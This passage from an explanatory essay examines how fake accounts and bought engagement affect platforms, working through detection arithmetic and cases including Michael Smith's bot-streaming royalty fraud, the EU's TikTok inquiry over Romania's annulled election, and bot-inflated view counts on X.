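The platforms count different things in their own reports. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, TikTok publishes the number of accounts it removes and describes the covert influence operations it finds. Meta publishes removals of fake accounts for Facebook but not for Instagram. YouTube counts the channels it removes for spam, misleading content or scams, and Bluesky publishes annual figures. When the team checked, X's latest report covered 2024.

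Even a complete count would not show how much fraud a platform missed. If F is the number of fake accounts and d is the share that the company catches, then:

removed = d × F

missed = (1 − d) × F

Suppose a platform removes 100 million fake accounts in a year. If that is 90% of them, it missed about 11 million. If it is 10%, it missed 900 million. The published total is the same in both cases. If the total doubles the next year, the company may have become better at catching fake accounts, or there may be more of them.

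Researchers who buy fake engagement know which accounts delivered it, so they can estimate d. Their estimate applies only to the kind of account these sellers use, which may be easier to detect than one that a state or a careful promotion firm has run for years.

A platform can miss a lot of fake activity that it is able to recognise. When the researchers gave TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, the fake activity on them disappeared, but similar activity stayed on the posts they had not shared. TikTok told the researchers that its detection was improving each year, and its results in their tests had improved since 2024.

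User reports helped less. Five days after the team reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them.

### Songs that only bots played

In the most profitable scheme that prosecutors have documented, Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, used bots to stream his own songs on Spotify, Amazon Music, Apple Music and YouTube Music, and collected the royalties. The scheme did not need the platforms to recommend his songs. The indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) alleges that he obtained more than $10 million this way between 2017 and 2024. The charges included conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit* (2024).

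Smith had described the arithmetic in an email to himself in October 2017. He had 1,040 bot accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day:

1,040 × 636 = 661,440 streams a day

At half a cent per stream, this would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would earn $3.18 a day, enough to cover a $10 monthly subscription in just over three days.

Size doesn't protect a streaming service from this kind of fraud, because of the way it pays royalties. The service sets aside a share of its revenue, R, and divides it in proportion to streams. If there are N genuine streams and m fake ones, the owner of the fakes receives:

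payment = R × m / (N + m)

Suppose R is $500 million a month and N is 100 billion. Smith's 20 million or so fake streams a month would earn about $99,000. If the service had ten times the revenue and ten times the streams, they would still earn about $99,000, because he would get a smaller share of a larger total. The money comes from other musicians, whose streams become worth slightly less.

Fraud filters limited what Smith could do. In 2018 a distribution company told him one of his songs showed signs of abuse, and later that it planned to remove all his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote that year. He needed a huge catalogue so that no song would stand out, and the head of an AI music company supplied him with hundreds of thousands of generated songs. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.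 By February 2024 he was boasting of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per stream.

In April 2023 his songs had 80.9 million streams on YouTube Music, nearly nine times as many as Taylor Swift's, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. If he had 200,000 songs on the service, each averaged only about 400 streams.

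Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). Smith also agreed to give up about $8 million. In a similar Danish case in 2024, a man received 18 months for using bots to play 689 tracks, Music Business Worldwide reported.

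The case doesn't show that any recommender changed what it played to genuine listeners. Prosecutors say Smith created accounts, made them stream his songs and collected the royalties. None of this required a real person to hear the music. His streams may have entered the services' training data, but a model would mostly have learned from them what bots play next.

If anything, the case suggests that promoting one song would have been harder. Smith made money by keeping every song obscure, but making a hit requires concentrating plays on a single song, which is what the services were watching for.

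His spending also shows that running accounts can cost far more than opening them. From 2020 to 2023 he spent $1.3 million of the royalties on accounts and on promoting the scheme. That is $130 for each of 10,000 accounts, about a thousand times the average price of an Amazon verification. He could afford this because every fake stream earned money directly. A seller could not afford it if fake clicks earned nothing until a genuine customer bought something.

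### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

Romania held the first round of a presidential election on 24 November 2024 and later annulled it. The European Commission asked TikTok for information on 29 November and on 5 December ordered it to retain data, according to the DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission opened a formal investigation on 17 December, after allegations that Russia had used the app to sway the result.

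The European Commission is investigating how TikTok dealt with the risk that coordinated fake accounts or automated tools would exploit its recommender. It is also investigating TikTok's policy on political advertising and paid political content. Both inquiries fall under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024), TikTok may have broken Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1), which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

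Thirteen months later, the European Commission's investigation was still open and it was still collecting data, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the slow response a danger to democracy. In separate preliminary findings against TikTok, the Commission asked it to adapt its recommender, but those findings concern addictive design, not the election.

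The Commission opened the case on suspicion, so its opening is not evidence that fake accounts changed what Romanians saw. Even a final decision against TikTok might not show that they did, because a platform can break the law by failing to assess a risk that never materialised. A platform can also be manipulated while following the law.

Investigators would need to separate several causes to show that manipulation had changed what the recommender promoted. A political video may spread because fake accounts liked it, because its makers paid influencers with real followers, or because many people wanted to watch it, and all three can produce the same rise in views. TikTok could estimate the effect of the fake accounts by removing their activity from its records, retraining the model and comparing the resulting feeds with those it actually showed.

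### Inflated view counts on X

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of false posts on X before the American midterm elections. AI-generated clips of actors and musicians, including Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher, had attacked Democrats since early September, and scores of other clips made false allegations against Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). BFM.ru's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that analysts linked the posts to a Russian state-backed operation known as Matryoshka.

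A million fake views on X would cost about €64 at the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found in 2025. If X removed them at the same rate as the team's other purchases, a buyer who wanted a million left after four weeks would have to order 2.3 million, for about €148. A very high view count on a video is therefore poor evidence of either a large audience or an expensive campaign.

The bots reportedly inflated the videos' view counts, which Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US* (2026) describes as an "illusion of popularity". This does not show that X recommended the videos to more people, because bot views would raise a post's ranking only if they changed the model's predictions of how readers would react.

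The inflated view counts could still have influenced the recommender indirectly, by deceiving people. Someone who sees that a video has a million views may take it more seriously or share it, and the recommender can learn from those genuine shares. Measuring this effect would require comparing similar videos with and without inflated counts.

### Crude volume or mere appearances

The size of the market could mean that simple methods work. Yang and colleagues needed only one server to get videos into YouTube's lists in 2017, and the coattails attack on Taobao requires no knowledge of the model.

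Cheap accounts also make an attacker's knowledge less valuable. In the Reverse Attack tests on Amazon's music ratings, a crude attacker would have needed 9,500 to 19,100 more accounts than a fully informed one to reach as many people. At 12 cents each, these would cost $1,100 to $2,300, which may well be less than the cost of hiring someone to collect data and build a surrogate model. If so, the optimised attacks in the research literature may be rare in practice because few people need them.

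Alternatively, most buyers may get higher counts and little else. Dealers sell likes, views and followers by the hundred or the thousand. A customer can see at once whether these have arrived, but it is harder to check whether a recommender has shown a post to more strangers. A dealer can therefore stay in business without influencing a recommender, as long as the counts rise.

Purchased followers are useful for appearance alone. A new shop with 10,000 followers looks established, and an influencer with more followers can charge advertisers more. In 2019 NATO StratCom COE in Riga estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. In the 2025 test, most of the other content the fake accounts promoted was still non-political, including cryptocurrency scams and commercial promotions.

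The dealers' income doesn't show which of the two readings is right. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit estimated that one Russia-based provider received about $265,000 in cryptocurrency over two years, and a British one about $124,000. These are modest sums for services that can supposedly change what millions of people see, but they cover only two sellers and one form of payment. Customers may also keep buying a service that doesn't work, because a video sometimes does well after a purchase for unrelated reasons.

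A researcher could get much better evidence by creating 200 similar posts, buying engagement for a random half and comparing how many real people saw each half. The platform would have to help, because an outsider can't reliably separate real views from fake ones.

For social media and music, the evidence fits the second reading better. Cheap views are known to raise counters, and Smith's streams did earn royalties, but neither the proceedings against TikTok nor the reports about X show a recommender responding to fake accounts. Crude volume is a more plausible explanation in online shops. The 2019 tests got some products into Taobao's public lists, and sellers can watch their own traffic to see whether fake clicks or purchases are working.
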